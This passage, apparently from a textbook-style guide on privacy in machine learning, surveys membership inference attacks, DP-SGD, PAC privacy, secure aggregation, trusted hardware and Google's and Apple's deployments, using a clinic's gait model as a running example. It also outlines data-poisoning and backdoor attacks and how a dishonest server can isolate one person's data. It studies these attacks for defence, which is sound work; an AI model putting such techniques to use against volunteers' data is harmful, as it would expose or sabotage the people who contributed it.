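Anonymised data used to produce poor models. Goldsteen and colleagues reduced the damage by letting the model guide the grouping:

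1. The curator trains an ordinary model and notes its predictions on the training data.
2. The curator trains a decision tree to imitate those predictions, with at least k records in each final branch.
3. The curator replaces all the records in a branch with one real record from near the middle of that branch.
4. The curator retrains the model on the result.

The tree merges records that the model treats alike, so merging them loses little information useful to the model. In tests with census and loan records, Goldsteen and colleagues found that this merging protected against membership inference about as well as differential privacy did at the same accuracy, and sometimes slightly better. It also works when an outside company does the training, since the training program doesn't change.

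They acknowledge that the method needs structured data and works badly with many features or very distinctive records. The phone model has 43 features, most of which could help identify a walker. The method also counts records rather than people, so Ana's 150 limping recordings could fill a branch by themselves. The program would then replace them with many copies of one real recording of her limp. Requiring k different people in each branch would prevent this, but it would merge her limp with other people's ordinary walks and erase the gait that the clinic wanted the model to learn.

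Sensor, voice and text data are hard to anonymise because the useful part is often the identifying part. An activity model learns from how people move, and Ana's colleagues would recognise how she moves. A voice recording still contains the speaker's voice after their name is removed. A message from "the only dentist on the island" identifies its sender without a name, and a person's writing style can be enough for an attack to detect their data. The attacker needs something to compare the data with, such as another recording of Ana walking, but a colleague or former partner could get one.

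The same difficulty arises with video. In *Activity Recognition on Avatar-Anonymized Datasets with Masked Differential Privacy*, Schneider, Sajadmanesh and colleagues (2024) replaced each person in a video with a computer-generated figure in the same pose, then used an image generator to make the result look real. This hides faces and clothes but deliberately preserves movement, because the activity model needs it. The researchers treat the replaced regions as completely anonymous, which seems too optimistic for anyone with a distinctive walk.

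### Practical defences without a guarantee

Membership attacks work best on models that overfit, so a curator can weaken them by reducing overfitting. The usual techniques, known as regularisation, include stopping training early, penalising large weights, switching off random units during training and adding altered copies of each example to the training data. Unlike noise, these techniques often make the model more accurate.

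Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues make the best case for this approach in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). They tested the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models on image classifiers trained in three ways. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object. The table shows the share of training images that the main version of the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

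| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: images found | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| More regularisation | 94.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| More regularisation and public pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

The attacker's remaining successes were also less certain. When one candidate in ten was a member and the attack used a stricter threshold, chosen without access to the target's training data, about 91 per cent of the flagged CIFAR-10 images were members after regularisation. Adding pretraining lowered this to about 71 per cent. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues suggest that curators watch the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data. This ratio was 71 for the original CIFAR-10 model and below 2 after regularisation.

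That ratio may be a poor guide to the privacy risk in a small pool. In the brain-wave study, the more accurate model's error was only about 1.6 times as high for new people as for those in the training set, yet the strongest attack identified all 20 people in the training set. A small difference on each record can still expose someone who contributed thousands of records. The two studies measured error differently, so the comparison is rough.

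The table also gives averages over all the images, which can hide the worst cases. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. If that person is Ana and there are 25,000 members, her exposure adds only 0.004 percentage points to the attack's average success, so the defence passes the usual tests even though it gives her no privacy.

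Real models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack found 4 per cent of members on average, but it found the most exposed image 99.9 per cent of the time. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something odd, such as a boat on land.

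Training 20,000 models takes too much computation for most tests, so researchers planted 500 deliberately unusual images, called canaries, and measured how often attacks found them. They tested five published or well-known defences this way, adapting the attack to each one. The attacks found canaries between 2 and more than 50 times as often as ordinary images.

Two of the defences failed in ways that matter for volunteers. One trained the final model only on artificial images and looked like one of the safest on average, but the attack found 72 per cent of its canaries. Artificial data therefore also need a privacy guarantee. Another defence taught the final model about each image using only models that hadn't trained on that image. The attack found 14 per cent of mislabelled images, but 53 per cent when a duplicate could also be in the data, because the information leaked through the duplicate.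 A volunteer who gives 150 similar recordings supplies many near-duplicates.

DP-SGD did better than all five defences, even with almost no noise. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and ignored the formal guarantee. With ε above 3,000, it classified at least 88 per cent of images correctly, while the best of the five defences leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. With ε above 100 million, it reached 91 per cent accuracy, and defences of similar accuracy let the attacker find at least 5.5 times as many canaries. Clipping probably explains much of this, since it limits the influence of the unusual examples that a model would otherwise memorise.

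A curator who can't achieve a meaningful ε should therefore still consider DP-SGD, but shouldn't advertise the result as a privacy guarantee. The tests covered one dataset and single images, and they used attacks known in 2024. Even DP-SGD failed to give reasonable privacy when the researchers raised its accuracy to about 92 per cent.

Practical results are stronger at smaller values of ε. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on a model that generates faces. Without privacy, the attacks identified 10 to 22 per cent of training photos at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With DP-SGD at an ε of 1, 4 or 10, they identified at most 1.8 per cent. The paper calls this a complete defence. This overstates the result, because the guarantee covers single photos and the test kept each person's photos either all in the training set or all outside it. The test doesn't show how well DP-SGD would protect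 someone with many photos in the training set.

The curator could also delete the data most likely to leak. Removing exact duplicates is easy and worthwhile for text, since models memorise repeated details more readily. But some models also reproduce passages that appeared only once, and removing exact duplicates would miss 150 different recordings of the same limp. Deleting the most exposed people's data doesn't work well. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that unusual records stay vulnerable even in models that don't overfit, and *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) describes a "privacy onion effect", in which deleting the most exposed records often exposes new ones. In a clinic's pool, it would also remove the data most important for training the model.

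### PAC privacy

PAC privacy, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, also gives a formal guarantee, usually with much less noise than differential privacy. It sets the noise by how much the result actually varies when the curator trains on different random parts of the data, so a result that hardly varies needs hardly any noise. Differential privacy instead sets the noise by the most that one contribution could ever change the result.

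The guarantee limits the mutual information, I, between the secret and whatever the curator releases. If an attacker starts at even odds, the chance p of guessing correctly must satisfy:

p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ I

An I of 1/4 allows a success rate of about 84 per cent, and an I of 1/128 allows about 56 per cent.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, apply this to language models that a company runs on its own servers. They argue that DP-SGD is needlessly expensive there, because it protects against an attacker who holds the parameters, while customers see only the text. Their method works as follows:

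1. The curator forms 128 overlapping subsets of the private texts, with each text in exactly 64, and secretly picks one subset as the real one.
2. The curator trains a small addition to a public model on each subset.
3. For each token of an answer, the public model proposes candidates and the 128 versions vote.
4. If they all agree, the server releases that token without noise. Otherwise it adds noise to the real version's vote, and the amount depends on how much the versions disagree.

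After a million tokens, an attacker trying to tell whether a text was in the real subset could be right at most 51.08 per cent of the time. The system still kept 74 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning.

This is a good argument when the model is hosted, but it doesn't apply to the two-stage design, where every device receives the parameters. It would apply if the model stayed on a server, but end users would then have to send their data there.

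The guarantee also doesn't stop the model from repeating private text. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made models memorise a canary, the system produced it about equally often whether or not the real version had memorised it. The attacker therefore learned nothing about which subset was real, but could still read the canary, and would have had Ana's phone number if that had been the canary.

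*PACZERO* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends PAC privacy to models whose parameters the curator releases. Again there are 128 subsets, and one is secretly the real one. At each step, the program picks a random direction and checks, for each subset, whether moving the parameters that way raises or lowers the error. If the result is the same for every subset, it makes the move. If the results differ, it adds noise to the real subset's result and uses that or, in the strictest version, follows the majority. The strictest version reveals nothing about which subset was real. On language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed within two points of the same training without privacy.

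Ertan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everyone in the pool, and they hide only which half the curator picked. In the strictest version, the whole pool's data determine the majority, and the only randomness is in choices that the analysis treats as public. An attacker who knew the other 33 volunteers' data could repeat the training with and without Ana in the pool and see which result matched. The zero-leakage result therefore doesn't protect Ana if being in the pool at all reveals a diagnosis.

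### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Another way to preserve accuracy is to apply differential privacy only where the data are sensitive. Masked differential privacy, proposed by Schneider and colleagues, divides each video into private and public parts, then clips the gradients and adds noise only for the private parts. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only in the private parts of one video. The usual composition and post-processing properties still hold. When ε was below 1, the models were more accurate than those from ordinary private training.

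Schneider and colleagues state that this gives no guarantee for a whole video. In their experiments, the noise protected only the real background, such as someone's kitchen, which was treated as private. The person's real movements were not protected, because the computer-generated figure that reproduced them was treated as public.

A partial guarantee, which covers only data marked as secret, suits volunteers with a few secrets that are easy to identify, such as phone numbers in dictated messages. It works only if the secrets are marked correctly and the rest of the message doesn't give them away. It can't hide that someone took part, because nothing limits how much the unmarked data affect the model.

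### When a volunteer is malicious

Limiting each person's influence also helps protect the shared model from sabotage, which consent and anonymisation do not. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a malicious volunteer could corrupt the model by supplying fake samples, an attack called poisoning. Person-level DP-SGD clips that volunteer's contribution to the same maximum length as everyone else's, however many fake recordings it contains.

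Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a limit on the damage. Let the attack's cost be a number that measures how far the model is from what the attackers want, with zero meaning complete success. If k people's data are malicious and δ = 0, then on average:

cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × cost before poisoning

This is the rule for groups of k people again, applied to sabotage instead of privacy. To divide the cost by τ, the attackers need at least ln(τ)/ε people:

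| ε | Attackers needed to halve the cost | To cut it to a tenth | To cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The protection is strong against one attacker when ε is small, but it weakens quickly as the number of attackers or ε grows. It is weaker still when δ is above zero, and a large enough group may then be able to succeed completely. The theory gives the minimum number of attackers needed, and real attacks may need more. Ma and colleagues built attacks that worked once they controlled enough of the data, but these did less damage than the theory allows.

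More privacy doesn't always make individual predictions safer. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines how many malicious participants a model with person-level privacy guarantees can tolerate before a given prediction might change. A moderate amount of noise raised that number, but too much lowered it, because a model that barely prefers, say, "walking" to "climbing stairs" can be switched to the other answer by fewer malicious participants.

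*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD's whole trade-off curve to derive tighter limits. It also covers backdoors, where the attacker alters both the training data and the model's later input. But its limits apply to the most likely answer over the randomness of training and prediction, while a curator releases the result of a single training run. Training many models on the same volunteers' data and taking their most common answer would use up more of the privacy budget ε.

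### When volunteers act together for a good reason

Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between sabotage and protest. One form of protest is algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to their own data so that a model treats them better. *Crowding Out The Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) shows that private training makes such action harder.

In one of their tests, a group added a small patch to the corner of its images of handwritten digits and labelled them all "8". The group succeeded if the trained model classified any digit with that patch as an 8. The researchers looked for the smallest group that could succeed almost every time. The group had to be larger as ε fell, and the same happened with colour photographs and a bank's marketing records. Their theorem is consistent with this, but it shows only that the success they can guarantee shrinks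 with more noise, so the experiments are the better evidence.

Solanki and colleagues worry that a company could use privacy as a pretext for weakening its users' influence, though they found no specific case of this. They also report that a group controlling just 1 per cent of the data cut a membership attack's AUC from 0.82 to 0.50 in a model trained without differential privacy. Such a large effect from such a small change needs replication, especially since the attack used only 16 shadow models. The effect also gives volunteers no guarantee of privacy.

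The trade-off would affect the clinic's patients. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of learning to recognise the gait of five people with severe limps well, and they coordinate their recordings to raise that chance. At ε = 0.1, they can raise it to at most about 8 per cent, the same limit that would apply to five saboteurs. They would probably achieve more by openly asking the curator to recruit other people who limp.

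## Whom must volunteers trust with their raw data?

Private training limits what people can learn from the shared model, but it does not restrain the curator, who must hold every volunteer's recordings to clip the gradients and add the noise. If a thief copies the recordings from the curator's server, even training with an ε of 0.1 does not protect them. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), in *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, calls protection of the finished model "output privacy" and protection of the data going into training "input privacy".

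*The power of synergy in differential privacy* (Beimel, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways in which collected data can harm people. Hackers can break in, the police can demand the data, employees can misuse it, and the company can use it for an unannounced purpose. Staff may also need to look at the data as part of their job. For example, Apple's 2026 opt-in allows for "review personnel", and according to a report that Tsai quotes, it is unclear whether these are Apple employees.

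### Who sees what

In the central model, assumed in the earlier sections, volunteers send their raw data to the curator, who sees all of it. The curator then trains with noise and releases the result.

In the local model, each volunteer's device adds noise before it sends anything. Suppose a curator uses randomised response to estimate how many people have diabetes. Each device tosses a virtual coin, sends the true answer on heads, and sends "yes" or "no" at random on tails. A person with diabetes then answers "yes" 75 per cent of the time and a person without it 25 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 30 per cent of the answers are "yes", the curator can work out that about 10 per cent of people have diabetes, since 25 + 50 × 0.1 = 30. A thief who steals the database gets only noisy answers. However, the curator still knows who sent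 an answer, which matters if the volunteers are a clinic's patients, because taking part reveals that they attend the clinic.

Federated learning keeps the raw data on the devices, but the model changes that they send can reveal a lot about those data. Secure aggregation hides the individual changes. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Each device computes its change to the model.
2. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its change and the other subtracts.
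3. The server adds up everything it receives. The secret numbers cancel, which leaves the exact total.

The server sees only the total, but a total over 34 people still depends on Ana's data, so it needs noise as well. Either the server adds the noise, or each device adds a small share of it before sending. In the second case even the server never sees the exact total.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, acknowledges that secure aggregation works only if the server and enough of the participants follow the rules. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes attacks in which a dishonest operator sends specially constructed messages to learn about one person. For example, if 33 of the 34 participants are fake, the operator can subtract their known values from the total, leaving Ana's value hidden only by her own small share of the noise.

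Secure hardware takes a different approach. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the people who run the machine. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google uses it:

1. Google publishes the program that will process the data.
2. Each device checks that the program is in a public log, encrypts its data and ties them to that program.
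3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to that program.
4. The program trains the model with noise and releases the result.

The operator can see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, but not what is in them.

This protection depends on the chip. Attackers can sometimes infer what a program is doing from side channels, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use, and Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. Their paper, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describes a Google system that performs secure aggregation inside secure hardware, so that a broken chip alone doesn't expose anyone's data. So far the system computes totals for statistics and doesn't train models.

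Secure hardware also can't make a bad program safe. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, consider hospitals that let a company train on their patient data with secret code that might be written to leak the data. Their system cuts the code off from the network and releases its results only through a differentially private step. This isolation slowed the training of one model by 3.6 per cent. They assume the hardware is secure.

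### The price of distrust

An average shows what it costs to keep raw data from the curator. Suppose n people each hold a number between 0 and 1. In the central model, the curator adds one draw of noise to the total. In the local model, every person adds a draw of the same size. These draws partly cancel, but their total still grows with the square root of n. Avent, Dubey and Korolova (2020), in *The Power of the Hybrid Model for Mean Estimation*, give formulas for the squared error. Their square roots are:

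central error = √2 / (n × ε)

local error = √2 / (√n × ε)

Here, ε is defined for datasets that differ by replacing one person's data. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the typical error is 0.00014 in the central model and 0.014, or 100 times as large, in the local model. The local model would need 100 million people to match the central model's accuracy.

| Arrangement | What leaves the device | What the operator sees | Error from noise |
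|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Raw data | Everything | 0.00014 |
| Local | A noisy report | Each noisy report | 0.014 |
| Secure aggregation, with noise added on devices | A masked number | The noisy total | About 0.00014 |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted raw data | Encrypted uploads and the noisy result | 0.00014 |

Secure aggregation can match the central model here because each device adds only a small share of the noise. Matching it is harder in training, where *Confidential Federated Computations* reports that models have been less accurate with noise from the devices than with central noise, which can be designed to partly cancel out.

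Every gradient step is an average, so training a shared model under local differential privacy adds this extra noise at every step. For the phone model with 34 volunteers at ε = 8, the accumulated noise was already 1.4 times the largest possible signal. With local noise, it would be at least 8 times that signal.

A small pool is therefore better off with secure aggregation or secure hardware. Secure hardware looks more practical, because the volunteers' phones can upload once instead of staying available for hundreds of steps. Secure hardware doesn't help if other people have to listen to the recordings to label them, but in the phone study's design the users label their own data.

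### A trusting few and a cautious majority

Some people trust a company more than others do, and many companies already have a group of beta testers. *BLENDER* (Avent, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) takes advantage of this by combining the central and local models. An opt-in group sends raw data under the central model, and everyone else (the clients) sends noisy reports under the local model. Both groups get the same ε and δ, so people choose only whether to trust the curator. Volunteers correspond to the opt-in group, and end users in the two-stage design would correspond to the clients, except that end users send nothing.

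The task was to find the most popular web searches and the pages people clicked on, so that a browser could store them. Each person contributed one record, made up of a search and a clicked page. BLENDER works as follows:

1. The curator counts the records from 95 per cent of the opt-in group, adds noise to each count, and lists the records whose noisy counts pass a threshold.
2. The curator uses the other 5 per cent of the group to estimate, with noise, how common each listed record is, and keeps only the most popular searches.
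3. Each client's device receives the list. It reports its owner's true search with a fixed probability and otherwise a random other entry, then treats the clicked page in the same way. Anything not on the list counts as "other".
4. The curator corrects the clients' totals for the known amount of randomness.
5. The curator averages the two groups' estimates for each record.

The last step gives more weight to the more precise estimate:

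weight of opt-in estimate = client variance / (opt-in variance + client variance)

The list makes the clients' reports far more useful. With 50 searches on it and ε = 4, a device reports its owner's true search about 37 per cent of the time. If it had to choose from all 4.8 million different searches in one of the test datasets, it would do so about 6 times in a million.

Avent and colleagues tested BLENDER on search logs from AOL, with about 519,000 people, and Yandex, with about 5 million. They assigned 5 per cent of the AOL users and 3 per cent of the Yandex users to the opt-in group. For the top ten AOL searches, BLENDER scored above 95 per cent on a standard measure of ranking quality at every ε from 1 to 5. The best earlier local method had scored at most about 30 per cent, although the two scores are calculated slightly differently.

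Blending can also make an estimate worse. The search "www.google.com" made up 0.34 per cent of the AOL records. The clients' reports gave 0.32 per cent, but the opt-in group's data and the blend both gave 0.04 per cent. This may be partly because the variance formula makes an estimate that is too low look more precise than it is.

The method still worked for short lists when only 0.1 per cent of Yandex users, about 5,000 people, opted in. But a pool of 34 volunteers could hardly produce a list. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the threshold is a noisy count of 24, so about 24 of the 34 would have to make the same search and click on the same page.

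### When a small trusted group helps

In a 2020 paper, Avent and colleagues studied how much blending improves the estimate of a simple average. If both groups come from the same population and the curator knows how much people's values vary, the best blend beats both using the opt-in data alone and putting everyone in the local model. For an ε of 1 or less, though, its squared error is at most about 2.3 times smaller than that of the better of those two alternatives.

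The table applies their formulas to 10,000 people at ε = 1, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It gives the typical error in estimating the average of all 10,000.

| Size of opt-in group | Opt-in data only | Everyone in the local model | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.065 | 0.0141 | 0.0138 |
| 500 | 0.0129 | 0.0141 | 0.0094 |

Five hundred trusting people are worth slightly more than 10,000 cautious ones, and combining them helps noticeably. Thirty-four add almost nothing.

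A small opt-in group can contribute much more if it does a different job from the majority. Beimel and colleagues prove that some tasks are possible with both groups together but not with either alone. In one such task, the curator has to find one of the most common of many yes-or-no traits and then measure precisely how common it is. The local model is bad at searching through many traits, and the opt-in group is too small for a precise measurement. The curator can therefore use the opt-in group to choose the trait and the majority to measure it, much as BLENDER does with its list. The researchers suggest this could suit genetic studies, which search many locations in the genome for links to a disease.

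They also prove that a small trusted group barely helps with some basic tasks, such as deciding which of two known distributions the data came from. Their proofs that some tasks need both groups apply only when δ = 0.

These results assume that the people who trust the curator resemble those who don't. Avent and colleagues found that their blend worked well when the groups differed only in how much their values varied, but badly when the groups had different averages. Beta testers may well be younger or keener on technology than other users, and a clinic's patients walk differently from the general public. Such differences don't weaken the privacy guarantees, but they may make the estimates wrong. The hybrid model also doesn't reduce the trust that volunteers must place in the curator, who still holds their raw data.

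### Google's keyboard

Google trains language models for its Gboard keyboard on what people type, unless they opt out. In 2022, a Spanish model became the first of these with a formal privacy guarantee, a person-level ε of 8.9. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 more than 30 Gboard models had guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. All these values use a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Brazilian Portuguese model reached 0.994 with more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 training rounds and each phone taking part at most twice, which few volunteer programmes could match.

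These guarantees covered the finished models. The phones sent model changes to Google's server, which added them up and applied the noise. Only two of the models used secure aggregation. For the rest, people had to trust Google's internal controls. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* reports that these controls kept staff from seeing any individual phone's changes. Engineers with permission could see the model after each round.

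Google has since begun training Gboard models in secure hardware. Daly and colleagues report that a new English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, these correspond to ε values of roughly 4.5 and 8. In a test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

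The improvement comes from having all the data available before training starts. Under the old system, a phone could take part only when it was charging and on Wi-Fi, so some phones took part often and others never did. One Japanese model used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The program can also space out each phone's turns. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system, so the same privacy guarantee needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

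In exchange, phones now upload encrypted training data, whereas before they sent only model changes. Anyone who breaks the hardware's protection could read what people typed. The models are also still small, with at most 10 million parameters.

Google made a similar change to how it discovers new words. Its old method added noise on each phone, with a local ε of 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that a new method using secure hardware had an ε of about 1.1 per week and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The privacy guarantee covers each week separately, so under the basic rule a phone that contributes all year has a total ε of up to 57.

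### Apple's private analytics

Apple has long used the local model for people who opt in to sharing analytics. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the privacy unit is a single event, such as typing one emoji. Apple's server discards IP addresses and any link between reports from the same person.

An outside study, *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), found that each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but the total for four uses of the data could reach 16 in a day, and the allowance renewed daily. An ε of 16 lets the odds change by a factor of almost 9 million, so the formal guarantee for a day's reports was nearly meaningless. The total matters less if nobody can link one person's reports. But people then have to trust Apple's server to discard the links, and the local model is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

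More recently, Apple described two uses in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. In one, Apple learns what people ask for in Genmoji, its custom emoji, by polling devices about fragments of requests. The devices sometimes answer at random, and a term shows up in the results only if hundreds of people have used it.

For email, Apple writes a large set of artificial messages and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and signals which is closest. Apple learns which artificial messages were chosen most often overall, and can use them to train or test its models without collecting real emails. A curator who only needs to know what volunteers' messages are typically about could do the same.

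Apple's photo statistics rely on secure aggregation. According to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, two server components each add their own noise, so people don't have to trust either one. The system measured how often people photograph 100 categories of scene at 1.5 million locations.

Apple says on its current privacy page for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September 2026, that it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect trends from people who share device analytics. Neither that page nor the account of Genmoji and email gives an ε, so people who opt in can't tell how strong their protection is.

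## How can volunteers know that the promise was kept?

Ana can't check a privacy guarantee by looking at the shared model, because its 6,406 parameters would look much the same if they had been trained with half the promised noise. She has to rely on the curator's statement, on software that matches it, and on tests by people who can run the training themselves.

### What a usable statement contains

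The statement "Trained with differential privacy, ε = 2" leaves out most of what Ana needs to know. Ponomareva and colleagues propose a longer checklist, and each of its main items prevents one way of making weak protection look strong.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| ε and δ | A curator can report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ |
| Privacy unit | An ε for one recording may mean little for someone who gave 150 |
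| Neighbouring relation | For the same training, a replace-one ε can be twice the add-or-remove ε |
| Training runs and releases covered | Every further use of the data adds to the loss |
| Sampling method | The calculation may assume random batches that the software never drew |
| Who sees the raw data | The guarantee may cover only people outside the company |

The ε of a training procedure depends on the choice of δ, so comparing products by ε alone can rank them in the wrong order. NIST (2023), a draft that the US standards agency has since replaced, gives the example of a single procedure with an ε of 1.45 at δ = 0.01 and 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than training with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

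They want curators to report μ instead, the distance between the two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart. It needs no δ, and for DP-SGD it describes the whole trade-off curve almost exactly. In one of their examples, an attack with a 10 per cent false-positive rate can detect at most 61 per cent of members. The limit calculated from ε and δ alone would be 99.95 per cent.

For a pool of about 5,000 people and two versions of the phone model, a curator could write:

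> We trained two versions of this model on recordings from about 5,000 volunteers, and we will not train on those recordings again. For both versions together, ε is 2 at δ = 0.000001, and μ is 0.447. The guarantee covers everything one volunteer gave, and compares training with that person's data to training without it. Each version took 1,000 steps, and every step used all the volunteers, so our calculation doesn't depend on random sampling. We clipped each volunteer's average gradient and added Gaussian noise with a multiplier of 100. We chose all settings using recordings that our staff made of themselves, and trained each version once. The guarantee covers what anyone can learn from the released models, but not what our own staff can learn from the raw recordings, which they can see. Our training code and privacy calculation are public.

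The value of μ comes from the square-root rule, √2,000 / 100 = 0.447. The head count is given as "about" because an add-or-remove guarantee doesn't allow the curator to publish the exact number. For the same reason, the program should divide each noisy sum by a fixed 5,000. The noise that builds up in each version is then about 5 per cent of the largest possible signal, so training on a pool of this size can probably tolerate the noise that the promise requires.

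Publishing more than one parameter also lets outsiders check whether the parameters are consistent. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a sample label for products that use differential privacy, lists an ε of 2.0, a δ of 10⁻⁷ and a ρ of 3.85. With Gaussian noise, that ρ and δ would give an ε of about 18. The label is a mock-up, but a reader could catch this kind of mismatch on a real one.

### Choosing ε

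A curator can start from the harm that volunteers fear. Suppose an insurer would refuse Ana with a probability of 1 per cent if she didn't contribute her data, and she would accept a rise to at most 2 per cent. Then e^ε can be at most 2, so ε can be at most 0.69. The curator then calculates how much noise this limit requires and tests on other data whether the model is still useful. If it isn't, the curator needs more volunteers or a simpler model.

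Curators often start from a target accuracy and accept whatever ε it requires. The tiers that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend partly reflect this practice. An ε of 1 or less is strong, up to 10 is reasonable, and above 10 gives weak or no formal protection. These tiers assume a person-level, add-or-remove guarantee, so a record-level ε of 8 doesn't qualify as reasonable if people gave many records. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the limit of 10 as a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal", and as roughly the point where complex models keep acceptable accuracy. The limit therefore reflects how models perform more than what volunteers can safely accept.

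NIST's current guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. According to the summary in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 count as reasonable. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, but values near the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully. The 2023 draft called an ε of 1 strong in most cases. NIST offers these figures as loose starting points and encourages organisations to assess the risk of the released result as well, especially when ε is above 1.

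Experts disagree about what value of ε is acceptable. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a privacy label, several recommended an ε of at most 4. One described anything above 10 as "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for data with many dimensions.

### The dispute over large values

At ε = 10, the definition lets the chance of an outcome change by a factor of about 22,000. Critics conclude that such a guarantee is almost empty. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, write that many large deployments have used parameters that give little if any meaningful privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the developers of differential privacy as warning that a large ε can permit "a form of privacy theatre".

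Defenders point to how well attacks work in practice. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model trained with a record-level ε of 320. Attackers were 15 times less successful at extracting training text from it than from an ordinary model. In another test, even an ε of a billion noticeably reduced memorisation. They find this unsurprising, since extracting a long message takes far more information than detecting who took part.

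The measurements are a good reason to use DP-SGD even with little noise, but the failure of known attacks doesn't guarantee that attacks nobody has invented yet will also fail.

Better reporting can narrow the dispute a little. The US Census Bureau stated an ε of 19.61, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for the data used to redraw electoral districts after the 2020 census. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the original guarantee to calculate which ε, with δ = 0, would limit an attacker equally. They got about 4.25 at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and 2.94 at 5 per cent. The stated 19.61 therefore made the guarantee look weaker than it was, but the guarantee was still weak, since it allowed true-positive rates of about 70 per cent and 95 per cent at those two false-positive rates.

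### How a guarantee fails in the software

Suppose the curator chose a good ε and stated it fully. The training may still not deliver it.

The most common mismatch occurs when a curator shuffles the data into batches but calculates ε as if each batch were drawn independently at random. Shuffling gives an attacker more information, because every pass uses Ana's data exactly once. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the mistake goes back to the experiments in the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai and colleagues (2024) attacked models trained with shuffling and found that the true ε could be up to four times the reported one. A curator who shuffles should report an ε calculated without the privacy benefit of random sampling.

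Tuning is easier to hide. Curators try many clipping limits and learning rates, keep the version that works best on the volunteers' data, and often report only that run's ε. Suppose they ran 100 trials, each with ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, and every step used every volunteer's data. Counted as one long run, the trials have ten times the μ of a single trial and a total ε of about 14 at the same δ.

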